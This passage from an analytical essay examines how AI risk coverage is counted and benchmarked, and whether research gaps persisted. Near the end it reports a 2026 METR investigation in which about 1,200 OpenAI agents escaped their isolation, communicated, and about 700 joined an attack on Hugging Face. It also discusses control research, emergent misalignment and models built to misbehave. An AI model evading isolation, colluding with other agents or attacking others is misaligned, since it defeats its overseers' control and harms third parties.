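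His refusal was reasonable, since corrections from one company's staff would make that company look more productive than its rivals. But the rule on blog posts favours companies that label their informal notes as papers. Adding all seven items would raise interpretability from 19 of 80 papers (24 per cent) to 26 of 87 (30 per cent). It would still be behind human feedback, which has 31, so the order of the leading topics would not change. The finding that Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers is less secure.

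A fairer way to find missing documents is to ask every company, as Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did in *Unmitigated?*, a study of which AI risks 200 of the world's largest companies publicly acknowledge. They tried to email 178 companies, asking each to check the documents already found and suggest others. Of these emails, 173 arrived, and 16 companies responded. However, this approach mostly improves the data on the few companies that answer.

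The study also shows that a single search can miss many documents. A keyword search of company websites found only 257 of the 539 documents. For several companies it found nothing relevant, so Saeri and colleagues retrieved annual reports by hand, which added 200 documents. AI agents that searched other sites, such as those of subsidiaries, found the remaining 82.

A public search can't find research that a company keeps private. Hung and colleagues mention a similar problem in government, where some national security documents may be classified and so missing from the archive they used. Researchers can at least show the stages at which documents dropped out of their search. One reader of the IAPS study asked for a flowchart, which reviews of this kind usually include, showing how the team had arrived at its set of papers.

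### Work published in another field

A thorough search can still mislead if it leaves out a field that contains relevant work. Many researchers who study harm from AI belong to one of two communities, AI ethics and AI safety. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,555 papers from the two, collected up to 9 July 2025.

The 1,775 ethics papers are all those published at AIES and FAccT since the two conferences began in 2018. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so the researchers built the set of 1,780 safety papers by adding work from 35 laboratories and individual authors to an earlier collection. They looked for words that were common in one set and rare in the other. They also drew up a list of 60 types of risk from ethics and 56 from safety over three rounds. One of them then read the titles and abstracts in random order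 and assigned each paper up to three types.

Only the safety papers used words for catastrophic risk. Collusion between AI agents also came up mostly in the safety papers. Working conditions and the environment were much more prominent in the ethics papers, and the use of algorithms to manage workers hardly came up in the safety papers.

Whether a topic looks neglected can depend on which field's papers are counted. A foundation looking for research on software that sets targets for warehouse workers will probably find a gap if it counts only safety papers, even though ethics researchers publish on the subject. Counting only ethics papers could lead to the same mistake about catastrophic risk. Reading more papers from the chosen field might not correct the error, because 75 per cent of the ethics papers and 60 per cent of the safety papers never refer to the other field. The choice of field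 matters less for topics that both study, such as explaining how AI systems reach decisions, flawed benchmarks and weak governance.

This division results partly from how Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose the papers. Laboratories known for AI safety are unlikely to write much about wages. Neither set includes economics journals, which probably publish much of the research on automation and employment, so a topic missing from both sets may still be well studied elsewhere.

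Excluding a type of document can have a similar effect. Saeri and colleagues left out *model cards*, which describe individual AI models, to study how companies govern AI as a whole. Of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI among the 100 largest companies, 11 acknowledged discrimination but only two acknowledged misalignment, where AI systems act against human goals. A developer that discussed misalignment only in its model cards would appear not to acknowledge it. The sample also omits several leading developers because they are not publicly traded.

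### Whether two readers agree

Even with the right documents, readers may disagree about which risks each one covers. The MIT and CSET team chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 after a six-document test. Hung and colleagues describe the test in a footnote but give no figures for how often the model and the human reviewers agreed.

Six documents are also far too few to test the rarest categories. In the federal set, the model found multi-agent risks in one in 76 documents. At that rate, six documents chosen at random would contain no example about 92 per cent of the time, and the test could not then show whether the model recognises the risk. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* describes a systematic validation study as still under way. Until it is finished, the team relies on spot-checks, which help it correct particular mistakes and improve the tool but don't show how many mistakes remain.

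The team later switched from a five-point scale to a three-point scale to improve reliability, but agreement should rise anyway when a scale has fewer points. Two readers might agree that a bill deals with fraud briefly but disagree on whether it deserves two or three out of five. If both scores become "minimal", the disagreement disappears, although neither reader has become more accurate. The change also doesn't resolve disagreement about whether the bill mentions fraud at all, which is the only judgment that determines breadth.

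Saeri and colleagues published much fuller figures for their study of companies. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to decide whether each of 7,085 passages acknowledged an AI risk and, if so, which of the 24. Human coders independently classified a random sample of 500 passages.

| Question | Measure | Model and a human | Two humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the passage acknowledge any AI risk? | Cohen's kappa | 0.64–0.88 | 0.43–0.72 |
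| Which risks does it acknowledge? | Jaccard similarity | 0.51–0.76 | 0.48–0.64 |

Cohen's kappa is 0 when two coders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Jaccard similarity is the number of labels that both coders chose, divided by the number that at least one of them chose. If one coder labels a passage "fraud" and "disinformation" and the other labels it only "fraud", the similarity is 0.5.

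The model agreed with the human coders about as well as they agreed with each other, or better. This is good evidence that using a model added little disagreement. It doesn't show that the model was right, because the coders often chose different risks for the same passage, and better software can't fix that if the definitions are unclear.

A single model tends to repeat the same error throughout the archive, as it did with governance failure, whereas six human reviewers might each misunderstand a different category, so that some of their errors cancel out. The MIT AI Risk Initiative advises users to treat the scores as a guide to broad patterns rather than as precise measurements.

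Saeri and colleagues also had a person check the result for every company and every risk, which should remove most false alarms. The check is less likely to find risks that the model missed, because the reviewer started from the model's labels, and the model was given only passages containing at least one of 165 search terms.

A human check also loses some of its value if the model influences the person doing it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used GPT-6 Luna to score how far each paper engages with the other field and how far it combines the two fields' ideas. When they scored 272 of the papers themselves, their agreement with the model, measured by kappa, was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where the scores differed, they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores if they found them convincing. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but these figures probably overstate how well readers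 would agree with the model without seeing its reasons.

### False alarms and rare risks

A low error rate can still make the count for a rare risk very inaccurate. The figures below are made up and assume that a coder reads 1,000 documents, finds 90 per cent of those that discuss a risk, and wrongly marks 3 per cent of the others as discussing it.

| | Common risk | Rare risk |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that discuss it | 500 | 10 |
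| Documents the coder correctly marks | 450 | 9 |
| False alarms | 15 | 30 |
| Total marked | 465 | 39 |
| Share of marked documents that are correct | 97% | 23% |

The count for the common risk is slightly low, but the count for the rare one is almost four times too high. An overall accuracy figure would hide this overcount, because the coder still classifies 97 per cent of the documents correctly for the rare risk. Almost none of them discuss it, and the coder usually records that correctly.

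False alarms make a rare risk look better covered than it is, so they can't explain a count close to zero. Even if all nine federal documents that the model marked for multi-agent risks were false alarms, it would have wrongly marked only 1.3 per cent of the set. The model marked no documents for AI welfare, so there can't have been any false alarms for that risk.

For these two risks, missed documents are a bigger concern than wrongly counted ones. If the nine documents are all correct but the model found only half of the relevant ones, the true number is 18, still under 3 per cent of the documents. If five documents discussed AI welfare and the model had an even chance of finding each, it would miss all five only about 3 per cent of the time. But this assumes that the misses are independent, and a model that misapplied the category could miss every document.

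To check the rarest categories, someone could read the nine documents in a day or two and search the other 675 for phrases such as "interacting agents" or "AI welfare". Checking a category with hundreds of mentions, such as governance failure, would take much longer, and the model is also more likely to produce false positives there.

### Papers, citations and years of work

After sorting the papers correctly, analysts still have to decide how much each one should count. Stein-Perlman objects that a count ignores quality and sometimes misses valuable research that isn't in a paper. He would like to measure the value of each company's safety publications, but says the best current method is to count the papers and perhaps ask friends what they think of them.

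The comments on his post show how much a judgement of quality can differ from a count. Ryan Greenblatt thought that, after allowing for quality, research outside the companies had probably done more for safety in total than research inside them. Bogdan Ionut Cirstea reached a similar view by comparing numbers. He wouldn't have been surprised if outsiders had written more than 90 papers on unlearning alone, a topic on which Delaney and colleagues found two company papers.

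If Cirstea is right, unlearning is a gap only in company research. But his figure is a guess, and Greenblatt's objection applies to it too, since two excellent papers might achieve more than 90 poor ones. Greenblatt gave no measurements for his own view either. Counts at least let other people find specific mistakes, as Conmy did, which is much harder with an expert's overall impression.

Other measures of research can produce completely different rankings, as in this invented example.

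| Field | Years of researchers' work | Papers | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defences against jailbreaks | 20 | 40 | 400 |
| Simulated markets for AI agents | 60 | 3 | 90 |
| Tests for deception | 5 | 5 | 600 |

Each of the three fields ranks first on a different measure. An analyst who counted papers would identify simulated markets as the gap, although more people work on them than on the other two fields combined. A funder would want to know how many years of work each field has received, but companies rarely publish how many people work on each topic. Citations are easier to obtain and give some idea of influence, but they favour older papers and larger fields, where more researchers can cite each other.

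Weights also matter when the unit is a company. Saeri and colleagues studied the 100 largest companies and a random 100 of the next 900. To estimate results for the largest 1,000, they counted each company in the second group nine times. Of the largest 100 companies, 32 per cent acknowledge no AI risk, compared with an estimated 62 per cent of the largest 1,000. Inequality and unemployment move from 18th to 11th among the 24 risks, although only six of the 200 companies acknowledge them.

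### Gaps that several counts confirm

A gap is more credible if it appears in different types of document. For each risk, the table compares the share of the 684 federal documents that mention it (Hung and colleagues) with the share of the 100 largest companies that acknowledge it (Saeri and colleagues).

| Risk | US federal documents | 100 largest companies |
|---|---|---|
| AI welfare and rights | 0% | 0% |
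| Multi-agent risks | 1% | 1% |
| Power centralisation | 3% | 0% |
| Loss of a shared reality | 6% | 0% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 2% | 25% |
| Competitive dynamics | 37% | 0% |

The evidence of a gap is strongest for multi-agent risks, which are also rare in published risk lists and in both studies of company research. This gap would disappear only if several searches had missed a lot of work. But it is clearer in laws and company documents than in safety research, where Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found work on collusion between AI agents.

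AI welfare gets almost no coverage in risk lists, federal documents or company documents. All three counts use the MIT definitions, so they could all be too low if the definition of AI welfare is too narrow. The finding that power centralisation gets little coverage has some support from outside the MIT project. *Most AI governance doesn't govern* found that companies' frameworks ignore the concentration of their own market. Its sample is small, but a different catalogue and a different reader gave a similar result.

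Devaluation of human effort is a gap in federal documents but the fifth most acknowledged risk among the largest companies. Its definition includes AI that reproduces people's creative work, so companies may be warning investors about their intellectual property while legislators think mainly about workers. Competitive dynamics shows the opposite pattern. A company has little reason to announce that it is neglecting safety to beat its rivals, and talk of foreign competitors may inflate the federal figure. An analyst with only one of these columns would misjudge both risks.

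Small differences in rank are much less reliable than gaps like those for multi-agent risks and AI welfare. In the federal set, environmental harm leads inequality and worse jobs by only two documents, so three misread documents could reverse their order. Lack of transparency, one of the best-covered risks, fell from third in the pilot that CSET announced in 2025 to fifth in the 2026 results, after the team had revised its method and added documents. By contrast, no plausible error rate could reverse the order of system security and multi-agent risks.

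## What coverage should be compared with

Even with a perfect count of the work on a risk, an analyst can show that the risk gets too little attention only by comparing that count with a measure of need. Hung and colleagues use expert judgement as the measure, other researchers use harm that has already happened, and a government might prefer to ask people which risks worry them.

### What 272 experts expect by 2030

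The fullest expert ranking is in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study. In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. The researchers, from MIT and the University of Queensland, asked 272 AI specialists from 37 countries about the 24 risk subdomains in the MIT catalogue. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

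For each risk, experts estimated the probability of five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic, by dividing 100 percentage points among them. Someone who expected moderate trouble might put 70 points on "substantial", 20 on "severe" and 10 on "catastrophic". The experts did this for a scenario in which organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks, and again for one in which they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

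Harm is catastrophic on this scale if it kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion, or does comparable damage in one of eight other areas, such as the collapse of democracy around the world or a total surveillance state. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks an average chance of at least 10 per cent of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if current trends continue. With practical measures in place, they still gave five risks an average chance above 10 per cent, and all 24 a chance of at least 5 per cent.

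A catastrophe in this sense need not kill anyone. The economic threshold is a loss of $100 billion, less than a thousandth of what the world economy produces in a year. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, but raised it because some estimates of current damage were already higher. They also concede that the levels may not match across types of harm, since a permanent authoritarian government might be as bad as 100 million deaths. Two risks that each have a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe could therefore threaten very different amounts of harm.

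The averages also hide a lot of disagreement. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes are. If nine out of ten experts put the chance of a risk causing catastrophe at 5 per cent and the tenth put it at 95 per cent, the average would be 14 per cent, nearly three times what most of them estimated.

Readers also cannot combine the figures into one probability. Eighteen independent risks of 10 per cent each would give an 85 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe in five years, a figure the researchers do not claim. They warned against this kind of sum in a press release on GlobeNewswire (2026), because the categories overlap and the scenarios may affect each other. For example, an attack with an AI-designed virus could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

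### Asking specialists about their own subject

People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to study its dangers for a living and to answer a long survey about them. The team invited 826 people directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them completed the survey. Other respondents came through professional networks or volunteered on a public form. Each person rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, which may be the ones that worry them most.

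Saeri and colleagues acknowledge all this, and they cite research in which subject experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records did. They chose specialists anyway because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that general forecasters lack. They add that their results are broadly within a factor of ten of estimates on forecasting platforms. That is a wide margin, since an estimated 20 per cent chance of catastrophe should be 2 per cent if the experts' estimates are ten times too high.

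A gap analysis depends more on the order of the risks than on their exact probabilities. That order would stay the same if all the specialists exaggerated equally. But 34 people claimed expertise in environmental harm and 163 in lack of transparency, and there is no reason to think such different groups exaggerate by the same amount.

One question avoids this problem because all the experts, whatever their speciality, saw the full list and picked up to three risks that concerned them most. Their choices overlap only partly with the severity ratings, as do the risks that stay above 10 per cent after practical measures.

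| Highest average severity on current trends | Above 10% chance of catastrophe despite practical measures | Most often among an expert's top three concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Dangerous capabilities (12%) | Cyberattacks and weapons (27%) |
| Competitive dynamics | Cyberattacks and weapons (12%) | Power centralisation (24%) |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | Environmental harm (12%) | Disinformation and surveillance (22%) |
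| Power centralisation | Inequality and worse jobs (11%) | Loss of a shared reality (22%) |
| False information | Power centralisation (11%) | Dangerous capabilities (22%) |

Dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks and weapons, and power centralisation appear in all three columns, so they are the safest choices for an expert benchmark. Other risks rank very differently from one column to another. Overreliance on AI, for example, ranked eighth among the experts' concerns but twentieth for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may worry more about prominent risks outside their own field, or that they care about harms the severity scale doesn't measure.

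### The most severe risks and the federal documents

Neither Saeri and colleagues nor Hung and colleagues compare severity with coverage for each risk. The table below is a new comparison that puts the two studies' published figures side by side.

Both studies use the MIT subdomains but number two of them differently. Fraud is 4.2 in Hung and colleagues' paper and 4.3 in the Delphi study, and the numbers are reversed for the subdomain covering cyberattacks and weapons. Matching by number would swap the two subdomains' counts, so the table matches them by name.

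| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe on current trends | Federal documents that mention it | Place among the 24 risks by breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 123 (18%) | 9th |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 251 (37%) | 4th |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% | 112 (16%) | 10th |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 21 (3%) | 21st |
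| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 91 (13%) | 11th |

The severity scores are so close that their order means little. The clear mismatch is in power centralisation, which the experts consider about as severe as the other risks but which only 21 documents mention. This is hard to explain as an error, because the lower end of the study's 95 per cent confidence interval for the chance of catastrophe is still 12 per cent, and even if the language model had missed half of the relevant documents, the true share of documents mentioning the risk would be only 6 per cent. Competition law, which the archive leaves out, might still cover some of the danger.

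If the model used the swapped definitions in Hung and colleagues' appendix, cyberattacks and weapons would have 160 documents and rank seventh. Either way, cyberattacks and weapons have several times as many documents as power centralisation.

A list of five also leaves out some large mismatches. Saeri and colleagues report that practical measures would cut the chance of catastrophe from AI pursuing its own goals by 8 percentage points, to 9 per cent, which implies a starting chance of about 17 per cent. That is higher than for false information, but only 38 federal documents mention the risk. Three of the five risks that stay above 10 per cent despite practical measures (environmental harm, inequality and power centralisation) also have 38 documents or fewer. These three might need stronger rules than the experts had in mind, or the experts might doubt that any rule would help much, in which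 case more documents would achieve little.

AI welfare and multi-agent risks have the least coverage, but neither is rated among the five most severe. The severity rating for AI welfare is almost meaningless, which leaves no usable benchmark for its coverage gap. None of the survey's ten areas of harm includes harm to AI systems, so the instructions were to use the human rights column and adjust it. Several experts said their answers reflected confusion about the question, and Saeri and colleagues warn against treating the low rating as a sign that the risk is unimportant.

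Multi-agent risks could still be a larger gap than power centralisation. Dividing 18 per cent by 21 documents gives power centralisation about 0.86 percentage points of catastrophe risk per document. Multi-agent risks have only nine documents, so they would exceed this if their chance of catastrophe were above 7.7 per cent. Most risks in the study are above 10 per cent. This ratio is crude, but it shows that the less severe of two risks can still have less coverage than its severity would justify.

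### The divergence score for sectors

Hung and colleagues compare the federal documents with a different part of the Delphi study, in which experts rated how vulnerable each of 14 sectors is to each risk. The ratings run from 1 (not at all vulnerable) to 5 (extremely vulnerable), and the researchers use the median. They rescale it to run from 0 to 1 and subtract the sector's share of the documents on that risk:

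rescaled rating = (rating − 1) / 4

sector's share = documents that mention both the risk and the sector / documents that mention the risk

divergence = rescaled rating − sector's share

Experts rated finance and insurance 5 for fraud, which rescales to (5 − 1) / 4 = 1.0. Of the documents that mention fraud, 20 per cent also mention finance, so the divergence is 1.0 − 0.20 = 0.80. For false information in national security, the rating is also 5 but the share is 44 per cent, so the divergence is 0.56. A negative score would mean that a sector gets more coverage than its rating suggests. The doubt about swapped definitions in the document counts also applies to the 20 per cent for fraud.

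Each sector has 24 of these scores, one for each risk. Hung and colleagues combine them by squaring each score, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Finance has the largest combined divergence of any sector, and public administration has one of the smallest.

A second version of the score accounts for depth by replacing the sector's share with a *coverage value*, the square root of the share multiplied by an adjusted depth. The adjusted depth is 0.1 plus 0.9 times the share of the documents on that risk and sector that give detailed measures. Without the 0.1, the coverage value would be zero when documents mention a risk only briefly.

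The result for fraud in finance would depend on how many of the documents give detail. The shares in the first column below are invented.

| Documents with detailed measures | Adjusted depth | Coverage value | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| A quarter | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| All | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

In the second row, the divergence is lower than the original 0.80, even though three-quarters of the documents lack detail. The formula uses a kind of average of breadth and depth, so depth raises the coverage value whenever it is higher than the sector's share. For a sector that appears in most documents, the same depth would lower the coverage value. This may partly explain why information and national security look worse once depth is included. Hung and colleagues attribute that result to coverage that is neither broad nor deep.

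Finance and health care have the highest scores in this version. When the researchers lowered the floor from 0.1 to 0.05, health care and national security swapped ranks, so the finding for health care is less secure.

### What the scores can't measure

Most of the scores are positive because of how the formula works, as Hung and colleagues point out. To score zero, a sector with a middling rating of 3 has to appear in half of the documents on a risk, and a sector with a rating of 5 in all of them. If every sector had a rating of 3, the average document would need to mention seven of the 14 sectors, but the average across the whole federal set is about four. A typical sector will therefore seem to lack coverage even if legislators divide their attention sensibly, so a positive score alone is weak evidence of a gap.

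Squaring creates a different problem, because it turns negative scores into positive ones. The invented sectors below have two risks each.

| Sector | Divergence on one risk | Divergence on the other | Simple average | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.50 |

Hung and colleagues want sector B to score higher than sector A, because a large gap on one risk may matter more than two moderate ones. But sector C, which gets far more coverage than its ratings warrant, has the same combined score as sector A, because squaring makes its negative scores positive. Setting negative scores to zero before squaring would remove the problem. Public administration is the sector most likely to be affected, because it appears in over half of the documents in every risk domain and has fairly modest ratings. Its combined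 score is low anyway, so the ranking is probably still roughly right.

The lack of a common unit is harder to fix. Nobody has shown that a one-point increase in vulnerability should correspond to another 25 per cent of the documents. If "extremely vulnerable" is far worse than "highly vulnerable", perhaps a rating of 4 should be rescaled to 0.5 instead of 0.75, and sectors with many 4s would move down the ranking. Hung and colleagues accept that the two quantities have no common measure and ask readers to use the combined scores only to rank sectors, but even the ranking can depend on the conversion.

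The scores also don't account for how many documents cover each risk. If six of the nine documents on multi-agent risks mentioned national security, the sector's share would be 67 per cent. National security would then seem much better covered on that risk than finance is on fraud, where a 20 per cent share is about 32 documents. A long document can also count towards both finance and fraud because it mentions them in separate sections, even if it never discusses fraud against banks.

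The finding about finance does not depend on the formula. Experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks and placed it among the three most vulnerable sectors, with information and national security. National security ranks first of the 14 sectors by number of federal documents, information fourth and finance tenth, and no choice of scale would change those ranks. One possible objection is that Commonwealth Bank, an Australian bank, paid for the Delphi study and reviewed its design, though Saeri and colleagues report that it had no influence on the data or the analysis. A stronger objection is that general financial regulation may already deal with many of these risks.

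### Counting harm that has already happened

Records of past harm don't depend on anyone's predictions. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) argues that good decisions about today's risks require understanding how harm actually comes about. The Carnegie Mellon University team studied 499 publicly reported incidents from two databases whose staff review each entry. For each incident, two of the researchers recorded who was harmed, up to two kinds of harm, and everything that had gone wrong.

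The most common cause was malicious use, which contributed to 198 of the incidents (40 per cent). Many of these involved deepfakes, such as videos of company executives that fraudsters used to obtain money, or sexual images made without the subjects' knowledge. Problems with how developers collected or used data came next, with 86 incidents, and false statements by AI systems contributed to 56. Most incidents harmed people who were not using the AI system.

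If this were the benchmark, fraud and disinformation would rank near the top. Both get fairly good coverage in federal documents, ranking seventh and eighth among the 24 risks. Environmental harm would rank near the bottom, because Li and colleagues found so few cases that they left it out of one of their charts. Yet it is one of the five risks that experts in the Delphi study expect to remain above 10 per cent.

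Much of this difference comes from how the databases collect incidents. Both define an incident as a single event, so they tend to miss harm that builds up over years, such as a gradual loss of critical thinking or the concentration of wealth in a few companies. Li and colleagues also warn that striking cases like deepfakes may be reported too often. A student who cheats with a chatbot has good reason to hide it, and a company does not have to publish the problems it finds in its own tests.

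The counts don't show how bad each incident was, either. A fraud that bankrupts a company and a fake clip that embarrasses an actor each count as one incident. When a report didn't make clear whether anyone had been harmed, the researchers assumed someone had. In one case, a chatbot had persuaded someone to have their dog put down, and the researchers classified the case as though the decision had been wrong. This is a reasonable way to sort types of harm, but some of the recorded harm may not have happened.

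The choice of incidents matters too. An earlier analysis by Velázquez and colleagues covered 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI and found mostly harm to users, little of it malicious. Li and colleagues think the contrast with their own findings reflects a real difference between generative AI and older systems. That is plausible, since an older recommendation system can't clone a voice, but the two teams also used different methods, as Velázquez and colleagues had language models classify the incidents and Li and colleagues read them themselves.

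Incident records are least informative about rare disasters. If a catastrophe had a 10 per cent chance of happening in any five-year period, a three-year record would contain no such event about 94 per cent of the time. The record would look the same if the true chance were zero, so the absence of past cases is very weak evidence against the experts' estimates. It is even weaker evidence about systems that don't exist yet.

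Comparing coverage with incidents can also make effective work look excessive. If banks and regulators worked hard to prevent voice-cloning fraud and nearly eliminated it, an analyst would find many documents and few incidents, and might conclude that the subject gets too much attention, even though cutting the work could bring the fraud back.

### What worries the public

Experts can estimate how likely an outcome is, but they have no special authority on how bad it would be. In a democracy, there is a good case for letting the public decide whether widespread job losses are worse than a small chance of a lethal attack. The experts in the Delphi study also rated AI users and other members of the public as the groups most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and people who bear most of the harm have a claim to help decide which harms get priority.

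Surveys of public concern are limited because people can only worry about risks they know of. Few could say how much price-fixing between AI agents concerns them, and a survey that explained it first would measure their reaction to the explanation. Answers would also depend on wording. "Losing your job to AI" is likely to worry more people than "a decline in employment quality", although both describe the same risk subdomain.

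Public concern isn't independent of the other measures, either. A well-publicised deepfake both adds to the incident record and frightens people, so agreement between the two measures may only show that both follow the news. Legislators who want votes also write bills about whatever worries voters. A close match between concern and coverage would show that legislators were responsive, which is good in itself, but not that they had chosen the most dangerous risks.

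A government could ask experts to estimate the chance of each outcome and members of the public to judge how bad each would be. This might have avoided the Delphi study's difficulty in equating deaths with the loss of democracy, although people would probably disagree about that too. It would also cost much more than either survey alone.

### Three benchmarks and three different gaps

In the invented example below, each document deals with one of three risks. Each benchmark is converted into shares that add up to 100 per cent, like the coverage figures. The number in brackets is the benchmark minus coverage, so a positive number means the risk has less coverage than the benchmark suggests.

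| Risk | Share of documents | Share of incidents | Share of harm that experts expect | Share of people who worry about it most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 30% | 70% (+40) | 15% (−15) | 25% (−5) |
| Weapons | 40% | 0% (−40) | 65% (+25) | 20% (−20) |
| Job losses | 30% | 30% (0) | 20% (−10) | 55% (+25) |

The analyst will find the largest gap in fraud if she compares coverage with incidents, in weapons if she uses expert estimates, and in job losses if she uses public concern. Weapons look badly under-covered when compared with expert estimates but badly over-covered when compared with either of the other two benchmarks.

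Converting the figures to shares puts them on the same scale, but comparing them still assumes that attention should be proportional to need. In the GlobeNewswire press release, the Delphi researchers announced a similar comparison to see whether companies' responses are proportionate to experts' concern. Such comparisons leave out tractability, which the Delphi study did not ask about.

The best benchmark depends on who is using it. A police force assigning detectives this year should give most weight to incidents, because its job is to deal with crimes that people are already committing. An agency that prepares for disasters would find incident records nearly useless, and expert estimates are a better guide for it despite their likely bias. A legislature has to consider both, as well as what voters think. It would find a serious gap in research on power centralisation if it used the experts'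 ratings, but probably none if it used incident records, which are poorly suited to detecting that risk.

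## Whether the gaps that were found lasted

Even when funders agree on what to compare coverage with, they have to act on old counts. Suppose ten people study a risk when an analyst's data end, and the number doubles every year. The analyst takes six months to publish, and a funder takes another eighteen months to run a competition and get a new researcher started. By then forty people work on the risk, and if returns are logarithmic, the new researcher will do a quarter as much good as the funder would expect from the original count.

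Enough time has passed to check whether the gaps reported in 2024 and early 2025 lasted. Research has grown on two of the topics that Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect. It is much harder to tell what has happened to research on AI in everyday use.

### Models built to misbehave

Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep avoiding work on model organisms, which are models built to misbehave so that researchers can study them. They allowed for one exception, Anthropic, because its researchers had pioneered the method.

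Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of the field, allows a rough check. It lists 21 outputs from Anthropic, 14 from Google DeepMind and 13 from OpenAI. Judging by the titles, at least three of these 48 are about models trained to misbehave. In one, Anthropic tested lie-detection methods on a range of dishonest models. The other two, from OpenAI, are about *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave in many other ways.

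The count of three outputs in a year isn't directly comparable with the earlier count of one paper in two and a half years, because the review includes blog posts and company announcements, and the two OpenAI items seem to describe the same research. The review's compilers also say they spent only about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of the topics. Still, the prediction was too pessimistic about OpenAI, and Delaney and colleagues were right to make an exception for Anthropic. The prediction may have held for Google DeepMind, since none of its listed titles clearly describes a model of this kind.

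One likely reason for OpenAI's interest is commercial. Its customers can train its models on their own data, so bad data could leave a customer with a product that misbehaves in unexpected ways. Delaney and colleagues had assumed that model organisms were too simple to teach companies much about their products.

Across the whole field, the review lists 17 outputs on emergent misalignment and estimates that 10 to 50 people work on it full time. It names only one funder, Coefficient Giving, with more than $1 million. This is roughly the outside support that Delaney and colleagues had called for. But the review has no category called "model organisms", so an analyst who looked for the old heading might report that the gap had lasted.

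Their prediction that companies would take up control (limiting the damage an untrustworthy model can do) has held up better. In September 2024 they knew of only one paper explicitly about it. The review lists 22 outputs in its control category and names all three companies among those working on control. Some of the 22 are about *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe, so the category is now broader than they had in mind.

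Safety by design still looks like a gap at the companies, since none of the titles the review lists for them proposes an alternative to deep learning. Outside support for such work isn't secure either. Delaney and colleagues noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long a leading proponent of one branch of safety by design, had moved away from that research because it doubted the work would produce much in time.

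The review also estimates how many people work on many of its topics, which the earlier counts of papers could not show.

| Topic | Outputs listed | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Testing what models can do | 34 | 100 or more |
| Control | 22 | 5–50 |
| Unlearning | 18 | 10–50 |
| Emergent misalignment | 17 | 10–50 |
| Theory of how multiple AI systems interact | 12 | 10 |
| Tools for testing and aligning multiple AI systems | 12 | 10–15 |
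| Safeguards, such as filters and monitors | 6 | 100 or more |

Safeguards have the fewest outputs in the table but are tied for the most staff. They would be the largest gap if measured by outputs, but the theory of interacting AI systems would be the largest if measured by staff. The staff figures are rough estimates, but they would have to be off several-fold to reverse this.

### AI agents that interact

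Delaney and colleagues were less sure that multi-agent safety would remain a gap. They expected it to matter more as companies built agents that act on their own, and Google DeepMind already had a team on multi-agent systems. But they thought unclear accountability might still discourage companies from working on multi-agent safety.

The field of multi-agent approaches is no longer empty, but it is still very small. The 2025 review has a separate section on it, which lists 24 outputs on theory and tools. The two staff estimates add up to 20 to 25 people, but several researchers appear under both headings, so the true number is probably lower. By comparison, Arb Research estimates that over 500 people work on improving models by repeatedly training them on better answers.

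Google DeepMind appears as a funder of both the theory and the tools, but none of the 14 outputs listed for the company is about interacting agents. Someone who saw only that list would conclude, as the 2024 count suggested, that the company did nothing on the subject. The policy gap has lasted longer. Hung and colleagues examined federal documents dated up to January 2026, and only nine of them mention multi-agent risks.

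Six months after that cut-off, the danger became much less hypothetical. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to communicate during a test in July, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Together, the agents did things they could not have done alone.

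The incident weakens one reason to expect companies to neglect the subject. All the agents belonged to OpenAI, so it was clear which developer was responsible. A company that runs thousands of its own agents at once now has a strong interest in knowing what they might do together. The incentives for studying agents from rival companies have changed much less, because it may still be unclear whose agent caused the harm.

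But rival companies can cooperate on some tests. The review lists a 2025 exercise in which Anthropic and OpenAI evaluated each other's models. They tested the models separately, but a similar agreement could let researchers put both companies' agents in one simulated market.

METR's report appeared on 26 August 2026, too recently to tell from papers or grants whether the attack led to more research. New papers this autumn would mostly reflect work that was already under way. An earlier sign would be whether companies start testing agents in groups before release, since a company can change a test much sooner than a university can hire a team.

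### Studies of AI in everyday use

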